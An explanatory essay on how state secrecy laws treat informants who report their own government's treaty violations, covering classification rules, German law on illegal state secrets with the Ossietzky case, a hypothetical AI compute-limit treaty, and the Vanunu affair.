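# Reporting a violation by one's own government when state secrecy law forbids it

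## How secrecy law makes reporting a government's wrongdoing a crime

A state secret is information that a government's law forbids people to disclose because disclosure could harm the state's security. Most state secrets are things like war plans, codes and the names of agents. But a government can also use secrecy law to hide unlawful conduct, such as making a weapon that it has promised by treaty not to make. The law then forbids the people who know of the violation to mention it. An informant is a person who reports a violation by the government they work for or live under, whoever receives the report. Weapons inspectors have at times depended on informants, and the drafters of proposed treaties on artificial intelligence now count on them as a check on AI programs that governments own, direct or classify.

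Informants usually break the law by reporting. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Only in America?* describes a survey of 20 European countries, all of which have criminal penalties for disclosing classified national security information.

### Who decides that a fact is secret

In the United States, a presidential order sets the rules for classifying information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) gives the text that Barack Obama signed. Information can be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall under one of eight listed subjects, one of which is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably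 be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The classification level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Lower-level employees must follow the decision to classify. An employee who summarizes a classified document must carry its markings over to the summary, and a leak does not by itself declassify the information. Someone who thinks a marking is wrong may challenge it internally and appeal to an interagency panel, but the procedure does not let them discuss the matter in the meantime.

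Many other countries' secrecy laws follow a British model. In *State Secrets Law and National Security*, Nasu (2015) lists Official Secrets Acts in India, Pakistan, Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda, among other places.

An American official who violates a classification order risks a reprimand or the loss of a job, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The disclosure is a crime only if it violates a statute, and several statutes may apply.

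### One report, three possible charges

Unauthorized disclosure, the simplest charge, applies when a person with a duty of secrecy passes protected information to someone who has no right to it. Espionage is gathering or passing protected information, and in many countries prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused was paid or was loyal to a foreign power. Treason is betraying one's own state, which in some countries includes passing secrets to foreign or international bodies.

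In principle, spies and people who leak official information are different kinds of people. The Law Commission's *Protection of Official Data*, a review of British secrecy law that the government ordered in 2015, dealt with them separately. It describes espionage as concerning people who set out to obtain sensitive information, and the disclosure offences as concerning people who disclose official information.

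The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Suppose an engineer at a state laboratory learns that a supposed pesticide factory is filling shells with nerve agent, although her government has ratified the treaty that bans it. She photographs the filling line and gives the pictures, with a map reference, to an inspector from the international organization that monitors compliance with the treaty. She commits unauthorized disclosure as soon as she hands them over. The photographs also help the prosecutor build an espionage case, because they show that she deliberately collected protected information, and more detailed evidence makes her look more like a spy. The prosecutor could also pursue a treason charge, because the organization's findings may reach hostile governments.

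Under German law, the offence can depend on who receives the secret. Section 94 of the *German Criminal Code* makes it treason to communicate a state secret to a foreign power or its intermediary if this creates a risk of serious harm to the country's external security. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the person wished to harm Germany. Publishing the same secret is treason only if the person aimed to disadvantage Germany or favour a foreign power. Publishing without that aim can still be a lesser offence. Lewik's *Disclosure of state secrets and negligently causing danger*, an English translation of section 97, gives a maximum sentence of five years for one such offence. A court would have to decide whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign power's intermediary. Russia's treason article names international organizations alongside foreign states, so the question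 does not arise there.

The maximum sentence depends heavily on the charge. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2016) compared more than 30 countries in a court brief for Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had received 35 years for giving military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. In at least 12 countries, the maximum for unauthorized public disclosure was five years or less: two years in the United Kingdom, three in New Zealand, four in Spain, and five in Belgium and Poland. Those limits applied only if the state did not prove espionage, treason, delivery to a foreign state or intent to harm national security. The maximum was seven years in France, ten in Germany and Israel, and fourteen in Canada. The brief was written to support a shorter sentence, so its guesses about how foreign judges would have sentenced Manning deserve less weight than its table of statutes, some of which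 have since changed.

The Israeli case of Anat Kamm best illustrates how secrecy law makes reporting a government's wrongdoing a crime. As a 20-year-old soldier, she copied about 2,000 documents from her commander's computer. After her service she gave them to a reporter, who wrote that the army had approved killings in the West Bank when it could have made arrests. Prosecutors indicted her for aggravated espionage with intent to harm the state, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. She then admitted to possessing and passing on classified material, and the espionage charge, which was based on the same conduct, was dropped. She was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, which the Supreme Court reduced to three and a half.

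### The state as employer, prosecutor and passport office

An employee who exposes a company's wrongdoing mainly risks being dismissed and sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though in some countries taking trade secrets is also a crime. But the company does not write the criminal law or run the prosecutor's office, and the state is often on the employee's side because regulators want her information. She can also find another employer, if necessary in another country.

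The same government that broke the treaty pays the weapons laboratory engineer's salary, decides that the plant is a secret, judges how much harm her disclosure did, and brings the charges. In a country with independent courts, the judge does not answer to that government, but may be less independent of it than in other trials. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), a set of model rules, observes that courts in many countries show the least independence and the most deference when a government invokes national security.

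A government, unlike a private employer, can also stop a person who reports its wrongdoing from leaving the country. Grigory Pasko, a Russian naval journalist, was released on parole in January 2003 after a conviction that rested on secret military decrees. Bellona (2003) reported that the authorities then repeatedly refused him a passport, although the terms of his parole did not require this, so he could not attend the session of the Council of Europe's assembly that discussed cases like his.

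### Where a report can go

An official channel is an overseer inside the state, such as an inspector general, to whom an employee may lawfully report a secret. If a plant manager has hidden the violation from his superiors, reporting it through this channel may be enough. It is a poor choice when the superiors ordered the violation, because the complaint may reach people who already know about it and reveal the informant's name to them.

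A treaty body or a foreign government can do things that no domestic overseer can, such as demanding an inspection or imposing sanctions, but reporting to one is also the most likely to lead to a treason charge. The press falls between domestic overseers and these foreign recipients. A newspaper can force a government to answer, but any technical detail it publishes is available to everyone.

The *Global Principles*, usually called the Tshwane Principles after the South African municipality where the drafters finished them, set detailed rules for this choice. Twenty-two organizations wrote them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. An employee should be able to go to an independent overseer without telling her own agency first. She may go to the public if the overseer fails to act, no overseer exists, she reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence,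 or people are in serious and imminent danger. In every case she may disclose only what she needs to show the wrongdoing, and must reasonably believe that the public benefit outweighs the harm.

These rules are not binding, and Nasu classes them as best practice to promote rather than a record of what states do. They also fit treaty violations poorly. The Tshwane Principles provide for reports to internal bodies, independent overseers and the public, with no separate provision for reports to a treaty body or a foreign government. Their list of wrongdoing ranges from crimes and human rights violations to waste of resources, but does not include breaches of arms treaties. The engineer could easily present nerve agent as a danger to public health, but someone reporting that a state had exceeded a treaty limit would find it harder to fit the report to the list if there were no victims yet.

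### Four kinds of protection

A state can exclude illegal state secrets, which are facts officials keep secret although they reveal unlawful conduct, from the protection of its secrecy law, so that disclosing them is no crime. The American order goes part of the way. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's text, officials may not classify information in order to conceal violations of law, but this ban depends on their purpose. An official who classifies the nerve agent plant to hide its location from enemy bombers can cite a military reason. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, set purpose aside and took the view that evidence of officials' liability for serious human rights violations does not deserve protection as a state secret. The Tshwane Principles come closest to the engineer's case. Under them, a state should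 not keep its possession of weapons of mass destruction secret, though it may withhold how it makes them. She could therefore report that the plant exists and what it makes, but not the production method. The difficulty with this approach is that she has to be right about the law before she speaks.

A public-interest defence lets an accused person argue that the public good of a disclosure outweighed its harm. The information stays secret, but the judge or jury may acquit. Canada and Denmark both have a version. In a Danish case that the Open Society Justice Initiative describes, an intelligence officer gave journalists classified reports about the lack of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In 2006 a Copenhagen court acquitted the two journalists and their editor on public-interest grounds. The officer had already gone to prison for four months, so in this case the defence helped the people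 who published the information but not the informant.

The Law Commission's provisional proposals of 2017 for reforming Britain's secrecy law included no public interest defence, and the Campaign for Freedom of Information and Article 19 attacked them as highly oppressive. In its final report of September 2020, the Commission recommended such a defence for anybody charged with unauthorized disclosure under the Official Secrets Act 1989, including journalists. According to SCL's *Law Commission issues final report on protection of official data*, public servants would also get an independent commissioner to investigate their complaints, with the defence in court as a fallback. Parliament did not add the defence when it replaced the older espionage statutes in 2023. Even where the defence exists, it helps only after an arrest, and an informant has to decide whether to speak without knowing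 how a court will weigh the case years later.

States can also bind themselves by treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2013) summarized cases against Moldova and Romania in which the European Court of Human Rights held that governments must limit their sanctions against public servants who disclose information in the public interest, including classified information, and in some cases may impose none. A government cannot quietly repeal a treaty as it can a domestic law. But the court acts after the punishment, and it does not always side with the informant. Pasko challenged his conviction there and lost in 2009.

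All three of these depend on the accused state obeying its own law or a treaty, but taking the person out of the country does not. Asylum is protection that a state gives on its territory to a person who fears persecution elsewhere. Resettlement is moving an informant, often with family, to another country with legal status, an income and security, at that country's discretion. Neither makes the disclosure lawful at home, and both require the informant to leave first, which again involves the passport office.

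### Should the state punish the disclosure at all?

The case for punishing informants is better than their admirers tend to allow. An employee who sees one part of a program cannot know what an enemy who holds the other parts could learn from a given fact. Because of this problem, the American order lets officials classify a compilation of individually harmless items if the combination reveals something new. David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, served seven weeks in prison for giving a newspaper 28 files, including agents' names. The judge who sentenced him made the related complaint that he had "taken it upon himself to decide" what the public interest was.

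Foreign intelligence services look for people with access to secrets and a grievance, and an officer posing as a journalist or an inspector can offer them a noble reason to talk. A rule that excuses informants also lets spies claim in court that they were informants. The Tshwane Principles make motive irrelevant unless the disclosure is knowingly untrue. This spares an honest informant an inquiry into her character, but it would also protect someone paid by a foreign power who published a true account of a crime. Finally, the employee took the job voluntarily and promised to keep the secrets, and colleagues whose lives depend on secrecy relied on her promise.

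The main argument against a ban without exceptions is that it also protects the violation. Officials who break a treaty in secret can classify the evidence, and the only people able to contradict them then risk prison if they do. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe made the general point in *Fair trial issues in criminal cases concerning espionage or divulging state secrets* (2007) that protecting official secrets must not become a pretext, and that people must be able to expose abuses of authority. If officials have no right to classify a fact in order to hide a crime, it is hard to see how an employee's oath of secrecy could oblige her to help them hide it.

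Harm is the harder question, and the amount disclosed seems to matter more than the principle. Someone who copies 2,000 documents cannot have weighed the danger in each, so the argument from ignorance applies fully to her. It applies much less to the engineer with her map reference. Her government mainly stands to lose a weapon it had promised not to have, and she can tell an inspector where the plant is without telling anyone how to build another. A confidential report to inspectors also spreads the secret less widely than a newspaper story would. Yet where a treason law depends on the recipient being foreign, she could face a graver charge for going to the inspectors than to the newspaper.

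## Carl von Ossietzky and the German rule on illegal state secrets

Since 1968, German law has not treated publishing the fact that Germany is secretly breaking an arms treaty as betraying a state secret, but a person who tells the treaty partner can face the penalty for treason. In 1931, before the law made this distinction, Germany's highest court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing a true report about a banned air force.

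### The Weltbühne trial

Article 198 of the Versailles Treaty, signed after Germany lost the First World War, forbade Germany to keep any air force on land or at sea. On 12 March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, which Ossietzky edited, ran an article called "Windiges aus der deutschen Luftfahrt", roughly "Shady business in German aviation". Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer, wrote it under a pseudonym. Most of the article was about aviation in general, and only the last page and a half dealt with the army.

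The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court today, summarized those passages in BGH (1992). Kreiser described two disguised military units. One was a coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa that really belonged to the naval command. The other was "Department M" at the Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield in Berlin, which Krüger, a member of parliament, had already asked about. According to Kreiser, Department M moved across the airfield and became a testing department of the aircraft maker Albatros because the army minister did not want to admit, if Krüger asked again, that M was also the first letter of "military". Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, and Kreiser wrote that not all of them were always in Germany.

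The authorities opened an investigation in August 1929 but took more than two years to try the case. The foreign ministry was reluctant, because a prosecution would amount to admitting the breach shortly before a disarmament conference in Geneva. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, heard the case behind closed doors on 17 and 19 November 1931. It refused to hear any of the 19 defence witnesses, and the defence was never able to show that foreign governments had long known about the units. The prosecution's own experts testified that the report was accurate. On 23 November the court convicted Ossietzky and Kreiser under the Espionage Act of 1914 and sentenced each to 18 months.

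The judges gave two kinds of reasons, the first of which was harm. They said foreign intelligence services could send agents to the airfields, foreign armies could adjust their plans, and the claim that Germany was violating Article 198 could have unwelcome consequences abroad. That last harm follows from any credible report of a treaty breach, so an informant could never rebut that argument.

The court's second reason was loyalty. It held that nobody has a right to publicly denounce a breach of international law, and that citizens who want their country to obey the law must turn to the domestic bodies responsible for it. In earlier cases, including one on the Versailles Treaty itself, the Reichsgericht had ruled that a fact could be secret even if it was unlawful. The legal scholars Hermann Kantorowicz and Gustav Radbruch had disagreed in print.

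The article makes the court's advice to use domestic bodies look poor. Krüger, a member of parliament, put a question to a minister, and if Kreiser was right, the ministry responded by renaming the unit. German regulations of July 1926 had also made it a crime to build aircraft for military purposes, with a maximum of three months in prison. Ossietzky's sentence for publishing an article about the air force was six times that maximum. A shorthand record of the oral judgment, which BGH cites, shows that the judges did consider the illegality. They accepted that the army command could consider itself obliged to build an air force out of necessity, but made no such allowance for the two men who reported it.

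Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky stayed and entered prison in May 1932. A Christmas amnesty freed him after 227 days. On 28 February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, the Nazi government arrested him again and later held him in a concentration camp. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935, although opponents objected that he was a convicted traitor. He died in a Berlin hospital on 4 May 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

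### Why the courts would not reopen the case

Ossietzky's daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm, asked for a retrial so that a court could acquit her father. A Berlin court refused in July 1991, and the Bundesgerichtshof rejected her appeal in December 1992.

The judges did not defend the 1931 ruling, but they held that German procedure allows a retrial when new facts or new evidence undermine a conviction, and that a mistake about the law, however serious, is not a new fact. The only relevant exception was for judges who had deliberately bent the law. Ossietzky's daughter raised it too late, and the court added that it would have failed anyway because the Reichsgericht's view was "not completely untenable" by the legal standards of its day. Ulrich Klug, a criminal law scholar, had argued that errors of law should also allow a retrial.

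That left the question of fact, which the court framed very narrowly. Foreign governments had to have known the exact facts behind the conviction, such as the renaming of Department M and the number of aircraft, before the article appeared. General knowledge of Germany's secret rearmament was not enough. Two historians tried to show that this test was met. One wrote that the French military had been fully informed, but he could not give a source. The other concluded that the Allies had known of serious violations and that the article had added details. The best document either could cite was a French intelligence report dated 18 March 1929, six days after publication. The second historian asked to see the file but was told that the French intelligence papers were not accessible, and this secrecy helped to preserve the German conviction.

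In November 1993, a Social Democratic bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Wiederaufnahmerechts* (Meyer, de With and colleagues, 1993), proposed adding errors in applying the law to the grounds for a retrial. Ossietzky's daughter had lacked this ground.

### Which facts are not state secrets

By then the federal parliament, the Bundestag, had long since changed the law for new cases. Section 93(1) of the *Criminal Code* (1998), in Michael Bohlander and Ute Reusch's translation, defines a state secret as something that only a limited number of people can access and that must be kept from a foreign power to prevent the risk of serious harm to Germany's external security. Stamping a document secret does not by itself make it a state secret. The Bundestag committee that prepared the 1968 reform explained that it wanted judges to be able to check whether secrecy was really needed. It also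 limited the definition to security against attack from outside and removed purely diplomatic secrets. Unwelcome political consequences abroad, which counted against Ossietzky, would not be enough to make something a state secret today.

Section 93(2) excludes two groups of facts from the definition. One is facts that violate the free democratic basic order, meaning the core principles of the constitution, such as the rule of law and the ban on arbitrary rule. The other is facts that violate arms limits agreed with other states, when Germany hides them from its treaty partners. Facts that are illegal in other ways, such as fraud in a tank contract, are still state secrets if they meet the first test.

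German lawyers call these facts illegal state secrets, though strictly speaking they are not state secrets. The officials' motive does not matter, whereas it does under the American order. Russia's secrecy law also lists facts that officials may not classify.

Under the wording about treaty partners, the exception does not cover a breach that the partners know about. The committee wanted to allow for old limits that all sides have stopped observing but nobody has formally repealed. Ossietzky's daughter argued both that the air force was illegal and that France already knew about it. Under the present rule, a defendant who proved that France knew could lose the exception, though the same proof could also show that the disclosure did no further harm. The text does not specify how many partners have to know when a treaty has dozens of members.

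It is also unclear how much detail the exception covers. The existence of a banned air unit plainly violates the treaty, but the name of the airfield and the number of aircraft are less obviously "facts which violate" it. Ossietzky was convicted for publishing details of this sort, and an accusation is hard to believe without them. A sensible court would extend the exception to the details needed to prove the breach, but the section does not explicitly cover them.

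### Why telling the treaty partner is still a crime

Section 97a applies to a person who communicates an illegal secret to a foreign power or one of its intermediaries and so creates a risk of serious harm to external security. The penalty is the same as for treason: at least a year in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. The section does not cover publication. According to the Bundestag committee, even someone who published an illegal secret to hurt Germany would commit no offence under these sections. The table shows the legal results when a disclosure creates a risk of serious harm.

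| What the informant does | Genuine state secret | Illegal secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a newspaper, with no wish to harm Germany or help a foreign power | Six months to five years, or up to ten in serious cases (section 95) | No offence under the treason sections |
| Tells a newspaper in order to harm Germany or help a foreign power | At least one year, up to life (section 94) | No offence under the treason sections |
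| Tells a foreign government directly | At least one year, up to life (section 94) | Same penalty (section 97a) |

Ossietzky and Kreiser would probably go free under this law. If Kreiser had quietly taken the same information to the French embassy, he could still go to prison as a traitor. The 1931 court insisted that citizens must never report their own government to a foreign one, and the reformers kept that part of its doctrine and dropped the rest.

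A person can also commit the crime before anyone receives the secret. Section 97a extends the rule against obtaining secrets for a foreign power to illegal secrets, with a penalty of one to ten years in prison. For example, an engineer who photographs a nerve agent plant may already be guilty when she takes the pictures if she intends to give them to a foreign government. This offence does not apply if she intends to give them to a newspaper.

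There is a reasonable case for the distinction. When a newspaper reports a violation, the country's voters and parliament learn of it at the same time as rival governments and can correct it. A foreign government that learns of it privately may say nothing and use the information for blackmail or military planning. The 1968 committee was also responding to a 1966 Federal Constitutional Court judgment on press freedom, and wanted to stop treating journalists like spies.

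But the distinction works badly for treaty violations. The treaty partner has a right to complain, and it can learn of the violation from the press anyway. An informant who wants to stay out of prison has to make the information public, which also exposes it to terrorists and states outside the treaty.

Section 97a applies only if the report creates a risk of serious harm to external security, and German commentators generally see no such risk when the recipient is a friendly state or already knew the secret fully and reliably. An informant who told a close ally might therefore escape punishment, but the treaty partner with most reason to worry about a hidden weapon is usually a rival. The freedom to publish is also limited, because section 93(2) only settles what a state secret is. An employee who goes to a newspaper could still be charged with breaching official secrecy under section 353b,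 a separate offence that the committee expected to fill some of the gaps left by its narrower treason rules.

### The informant who is wrong about the law

An employee who sees only one part of a lawful program may mistakenly think that it violates a treaty. If she discloses it, she has betrayed a genuine state secret, and under Section 97b a court will convict her if she was to blame for the mistake, did not act in order to prevent the supposed violation, or used disclosure when it was not an appropriate means of preventing it. Disclosure is typically not appropriate if she did not first ask a member of the Bundestag for help.

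Public officials, soldiers and some other people under a formal duty of secrecy must also first seek a remedy from a superior, or they are liable. The *Criminal Code* contains no exception for cases where the superior ordered the violation. The engineer at the state laboratory would have to warn the people she suspects, who could then destroy the evidence or take away her access to it.

These steps matter legally only to informants who turn out to be wrong, because an informant who is right has disclosed no state secret and needs no excuse. But she cannot be sure beforehand that she is right, so a careful informant would take the steps in every case.

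Even telling a member of parliament carries some risk. The Bundestag committee thought that members were not unauthorized recipients, so telling one would be no offence. Most later commentators disagree, accepting that the competent parliamentary committees may receive state secrets but not that every member may. On their view, an informant who is wrong about the violation could commit an offence by following the route that section 97b recommends.

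Read literally, the section also produces an odd result. A person who blamelessly mistakes a lawful program for an illegal one and tells a foreign government about it might escape punishment if she meets all the conditions, while a person who correctly reported an illegal program would be punishable under section 97a. A court could avoid this result by holding that a private report to a foreign government is never an appropriate means.

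### Is a treaty body a foreign power?

Reported convictions under section 97a are hard to find, so there is little case law on how a court would treat a report to an international inspectorate. The best guide is section 94, which describes the recipient in the same words. In BGH (1993), a case against former East German intelligence officers, the Bundesgerichtshof considered who counts as a representative of a foreign power. Commentators reserve the term for people in leading positions who embody that power. They usually define an intermediary as someone who works for the foreign power or on its instructions, so that the secret can be expected to reach its representatives.

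An inspector employed by a treaty body fits neither description well. Other parts of the *Criminal Code* support this reading. The section on sabotage agents refers to a "government, organisation or institution" outside Germany, and the sections on terrorism mention international organizations alongside states. Parliament could have used similar words in section 97a but did not. If the treaty body is merely an unauthorized recipient, telling it about an illegal secret is no more a crime under the treason sections than telling a newspaper.

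A prosecutor could still argue that the inspectors were the engineer's messengers if she knew they would pass her photographs to rival governments. Treaty bodies report to their member states, and the 1968 committee explained that a person can communicate a secret directly to a foreign power through a messenger who acts in good faith. Her position would be stronger if she asked the inspectors to check the site themselves and keep her material confidential, and weaker if she asked them to circulate it. An inspector secretly working for a foreign intelligence service would be an intermediary in the ordinary sense, but a court could convict the engineer of intentional betrayal only if she knew this or at least accepted that it was possible.

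On balance, the text favours the engineer. But her argument is untested, and if it failed, she would face at least a year in prison.

### Would a limit on AI training count as an arms limit?

Suppose Germany joined a treaty limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, then secretly exceeded the limit in a state program. Publishing that fact would be safe under section 93(2) only if the limit was a restriction on armaments. The German term, *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, covers less than restrictions on dangerous technology in general.

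The committee tied the exception to whatever arms limits Germany had accepted in international treaties, such as the treaty of the Western European Union, a former defence alliance. It deliberately did not confine the exception to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the exception can extend to weapons that nobody had thought of in 1968. An informant would have a good case that it covers a treaty limit that applied to military models, or one that states adopted to stop an arms race. The same argument would not work for a voluntary declaration by governments, because the committee was writing about treaty obligations.

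A general limit on training is a harder case. Most of the models it covered would be for civilian use, and a prosecutor could argue that limiting computing power restricts armaments no more than limiting electricity would. The defence could reply that civilian technology often has military uses, and that the Weimar army hid part of its air force inside an airline. The outcome might depend on who ran the program and what it was for. Training a model in a laboratory under military command would look much more like armament than training one in a ministry for use in tax offices.

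Criminal courts may not stretch an offence by analogy to convict someone, but this rule would not prevent them from reading the exception for illegal secrets broadly. A wider exception can only help the accused, because it makes publication lawful, while reporting a secret to a foreign power carries the same penalty whether the secret is legal or illegal.

If the court still took the narrow view, the secret training run would be an ordinary state secret, provided revealing it risked serious harm to external security. An informant who had told a newspaper would then have to rely on section 97b. The judges would ask whether she was to blame for misreading a term that no court had applied to AI, and whether she had first gone to her superior and to a member of parliament. The treaty's drafters could remove most of this doubt by stating that its limits are restrictions on armaments. That would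 protect an informant who published, but section 97a would still apply if she told another member state.

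## Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, told a British newspaper in 1986 that his country was making nuclear weapons. The German exception for illegal secrets would not have helped him, because it covers arms limits a state has accepted by treaty. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to build nuclear weapons. Vanunu therefore exposed a secret weapons program but no breach of the treaty. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, a court in Jerusalem convicted him behind closed doors, and he spent 18 years in prison. Forty years after the kidnapping, he still may not leave Israel (Hall, 2026, *40 years later*).

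### The job at Dimona

In 1976, Vanunu began working at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near Dimona. He signed a contract that forbade him to disclose sensitive material and promised not to visit Arab or Communist countries for five years after leaving. He worked in Machon 2, an underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and shaped it into weapon parts.

The 1982 war in Lebanon turned Vanunu against the government. He took a part-time degree, campaigned for the rights of Arab citizens, and attracted the attention of Dimona's security office, which questioned him three times in 1984. Officers warned him not to disclose anything but left him in his job. According to the Israeli Supreme Court (2004), he decided in his last two years there to collect secrets for publication, and on night shifts he entered departments that were off limits to him and photographed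 documents he did not always understand.

On two consecutive nights in September 1985, Vanunu took about sixty photographs (57 by one count), including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb components. He resigned the next month and left with severance pay and a letter praising his work.

Vanunu carried the film and his notes out of Israel in January 1986 and travelled through Asia to Sydney, where he drove a taxi and joined an Anglican church. There he met Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, who told him the story might be worth up to a million dollars. Guerrero failed to interest *Newsweek* and then approached the *Sunday Times* in London. The paper sent a reporter, Peter Hounam, to Sydney, and on 10 September 1986 Hounam and Vanunu flew to London.

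### How the newspaper checked him, and where 150 weapons came from

The *Sunday Times* had recently been deceived by the forged Hitler diaries and wanted to avoid another hoax, so it sent a reporter to Israel, where Vanunu's neighbours and people at his university confirmed his identity. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) describes the technical checks. Journalists questioned him over four weeks. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, interviewed him to look for scientific errors and was convinced. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript in the week before publication. Scientists still working in the British nuclear industry also reviewed the evidence but asked not to be named.

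Vanunu could describe the process and the amounts of material, and other people calculated the number of weapons from this. One common estimate of about 150 weapons is based on production of about 30 kg of plutonium a year and about 4 kg per weapon. That would require 600 kg, or twenty years of production at a constant rate, from roughly 1966 to 1986. Vanunu worked at the plant for only about nine of those years, so more than half of the total is an extrapolation from what he saw.

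The newspaper printed a higher rate of 40 kg a year, enough for ten bombs. Over twenty years, that would make 200 weapons, the top of the newspaper's published range of 100 to 200.

For *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) went back to the transcripts of Vanunu's testimony and simulated the reactor. They found that his testimony supports two very different rates of annual plutonium production. He described a liquid containing about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre, flowing at 20.9 litres an hour. If the plant ran day and night for 242 days a year, it produced about 21 kg a year. But he also said workers cast nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each weighing 130 grams, which comes to about 40 kg over the same working year.

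Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the higher figure is most likely wrong, because the reactor would have needed more power and uranium than its design could practically allow. They suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium that Israel was recasting for new weapons without Vanunu's knowledge. They also estimate lower production in the early years. The table applies his figure of 4 kg a weapon to each estimate.

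| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Period | Total | Weapons at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest newspaper figure (The Sunday Times) | 40 kg | 20 years | 800 kg | 200 |
| Common estimate | 30 kg | 20 years | 600 kg | 150 |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin | 10 kg to 1970, then 20 kg | 1964–1986 | 390 kg | about 98 |

The last row is also uncertain because it assumes that Israel upgraded the reactor's cooling system, which satellite pictures cannot confirm, and that all the plutonium went into weapons. According to Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production*, Vanunu put the amount of plutonium in each bomb at about 4.4 kg. Using that figure would lower every number in the final column.

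An honest employee with good access could therefore lead experts to misjudge the size of the program by a factor of two. Vanunu's main claim, that Israel was making nuclear weapons in quantity, has held up much better. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin report broad agreement that his information was genuine.

### How Israel reached him in London

The Israeli government knew what Vanunu was doing before he landed in London. Vanunu had trusted an intermediary, Guerrero, with his identity and evidence before he had any protection. According to Louis Toscano, an American journalist, Guerrero went to the Israeli consulate in August, hoping for money, and offered to help find a "traitor". He later handed over copies of four photographs. On 7 September, three days before Vanunu's flight, two men who said they were from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, questioned Vanunu's brother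 about him. Guerrero also sold the story to the *Sunday Mirror*, a rival newspaper.

The *Sunday Times* then showed some of the photographs to the Israeli embassy and asked for a response. This was fair to Israel, and the embassy's confirmation that Vanunu had worked at Dimona strengthened the story. But while Vanunu was still waiting in England, the government also learned from the photographs how much he had given away.

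Only journalists guarded Vanunu, and nobody had arranged asylum or police protection for him. The paper moved him to a remote lodge in Hertfordshire, but he grew bored and asked to return to London. There he used a false name to check into his first hotel, where Guerrero had also stayed. On Regent Street Vanunu ran into an Israeli he knew, and when they met again, Vanunu told him about his plan to reveal Dimona's secrets.

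The newspaper's caution made Vanunu's account credible but kept him in danger for longer. According to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, he became irritated with his minders and upset that the paper kept delaying publication, and started going for walks alone. In Leicester Square he met Cheryl Ben Tov, an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist.

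Israel's prime minister, Shimon Peres, did not want to damage his good relationship with Margaret Thatcher, and the agents had instructions to do nothing in London that might harm it. Vanunu was therefore safer in Britain than he appeared to be. On 30 September he flew to Rome with Ben Tov for a holiday. Mossad agents overpowered and drugged him in an apartment, drove him to the coast and put him on an Israeli naval vessel disguised as a merchant ship. The *Sunday Times* published his story on 5 October, while he was at sea. Shabtai Shavit, a former head of the Mossad, said in 2004 that officials had also considered killing him.

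Israel did not admit until 9 November that it was holding Vanunu. He wrote the date, the place and his flight number on his palm and pressed it against the window of a prison van, so reporters learned how he had got to Israel. Italy opened an investigation, and its prime minister, Bettino Craxi, complained that Israel was not helping, but neither Italy nor Britain got him back.

If the paper had published sooner, Israel would no longer have had reason to seize Vanunu to stop the story, but it could still have wanted to punish him and learn what else he knew. Asylum in Britain would have given the British government a clearer duty towards him, but it would not have stopped him from getting on the plane. He probably needed someone whose job was to keep him safe, with the authority to warn him about Cindy and the money to make hiding bearable. Intelligence services have provided this kind of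 protection to defecting weapons scientists whose knowledge they wanted. But Vanunu's secrets embarrassed a friendly government and, according to Hall, were already known to informed circles in Britain and the United States.

### The closed trial

The trial opened in the Jerusalem District Court on 30 August 1987. Guards brought Vanunu in with a motorcycle helmet on his head to hide his face, and turned on police sirens to drown him out when he shouted to reporters. Hounam and Barnaby testified for the defence. Officials warned Hounam that they would arrest him if he reported even his own testimony.

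In March 1988 the three judges convicted Vanunu of aiding the enemy in its war against Israel, giving out secret information with the aim of harming the state's security, and collecting secret information with the same aim. They sentenced him to 18 years, counted from October 1986. Treason can carry the death penalty in Israel, but the prosecutor did not ask for it. The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal against the conviction and the sentence. The government kept the trial record secret until late 1999, when it allowed a newspaper to print censored extracts.

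The charge of aiding the enemy is surprising. In the Supreme Court's later summary of the case, Vanunu's secrets went to a journalist, the newspaper's investigators and Barnaby, and no enemy agent appears. Israel's enemies could read the newspaper, but by that reasoning almost any large leak to the press about defence could be treason. Germany's requirement of a hostile aim would have protected Vanunu only if the judges had believed his account of his motives, and the Israeli judges found that he aimed to harm the state's security.

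Vanunu told his interrogators before his release that he was "neither a traitor nor a spy" and had wanted the world to know what was happening. According to Amnesty International (2016), Barnaby also thought that Vanunu acted out of a belief that the Israeli and international public had a right to know about the weapons. The Supreme Court described a man with an "extremist-leftist worldview" whose resentment grew when he found his name on a list of layoffs. He may have acted out of both conviction and resentment.

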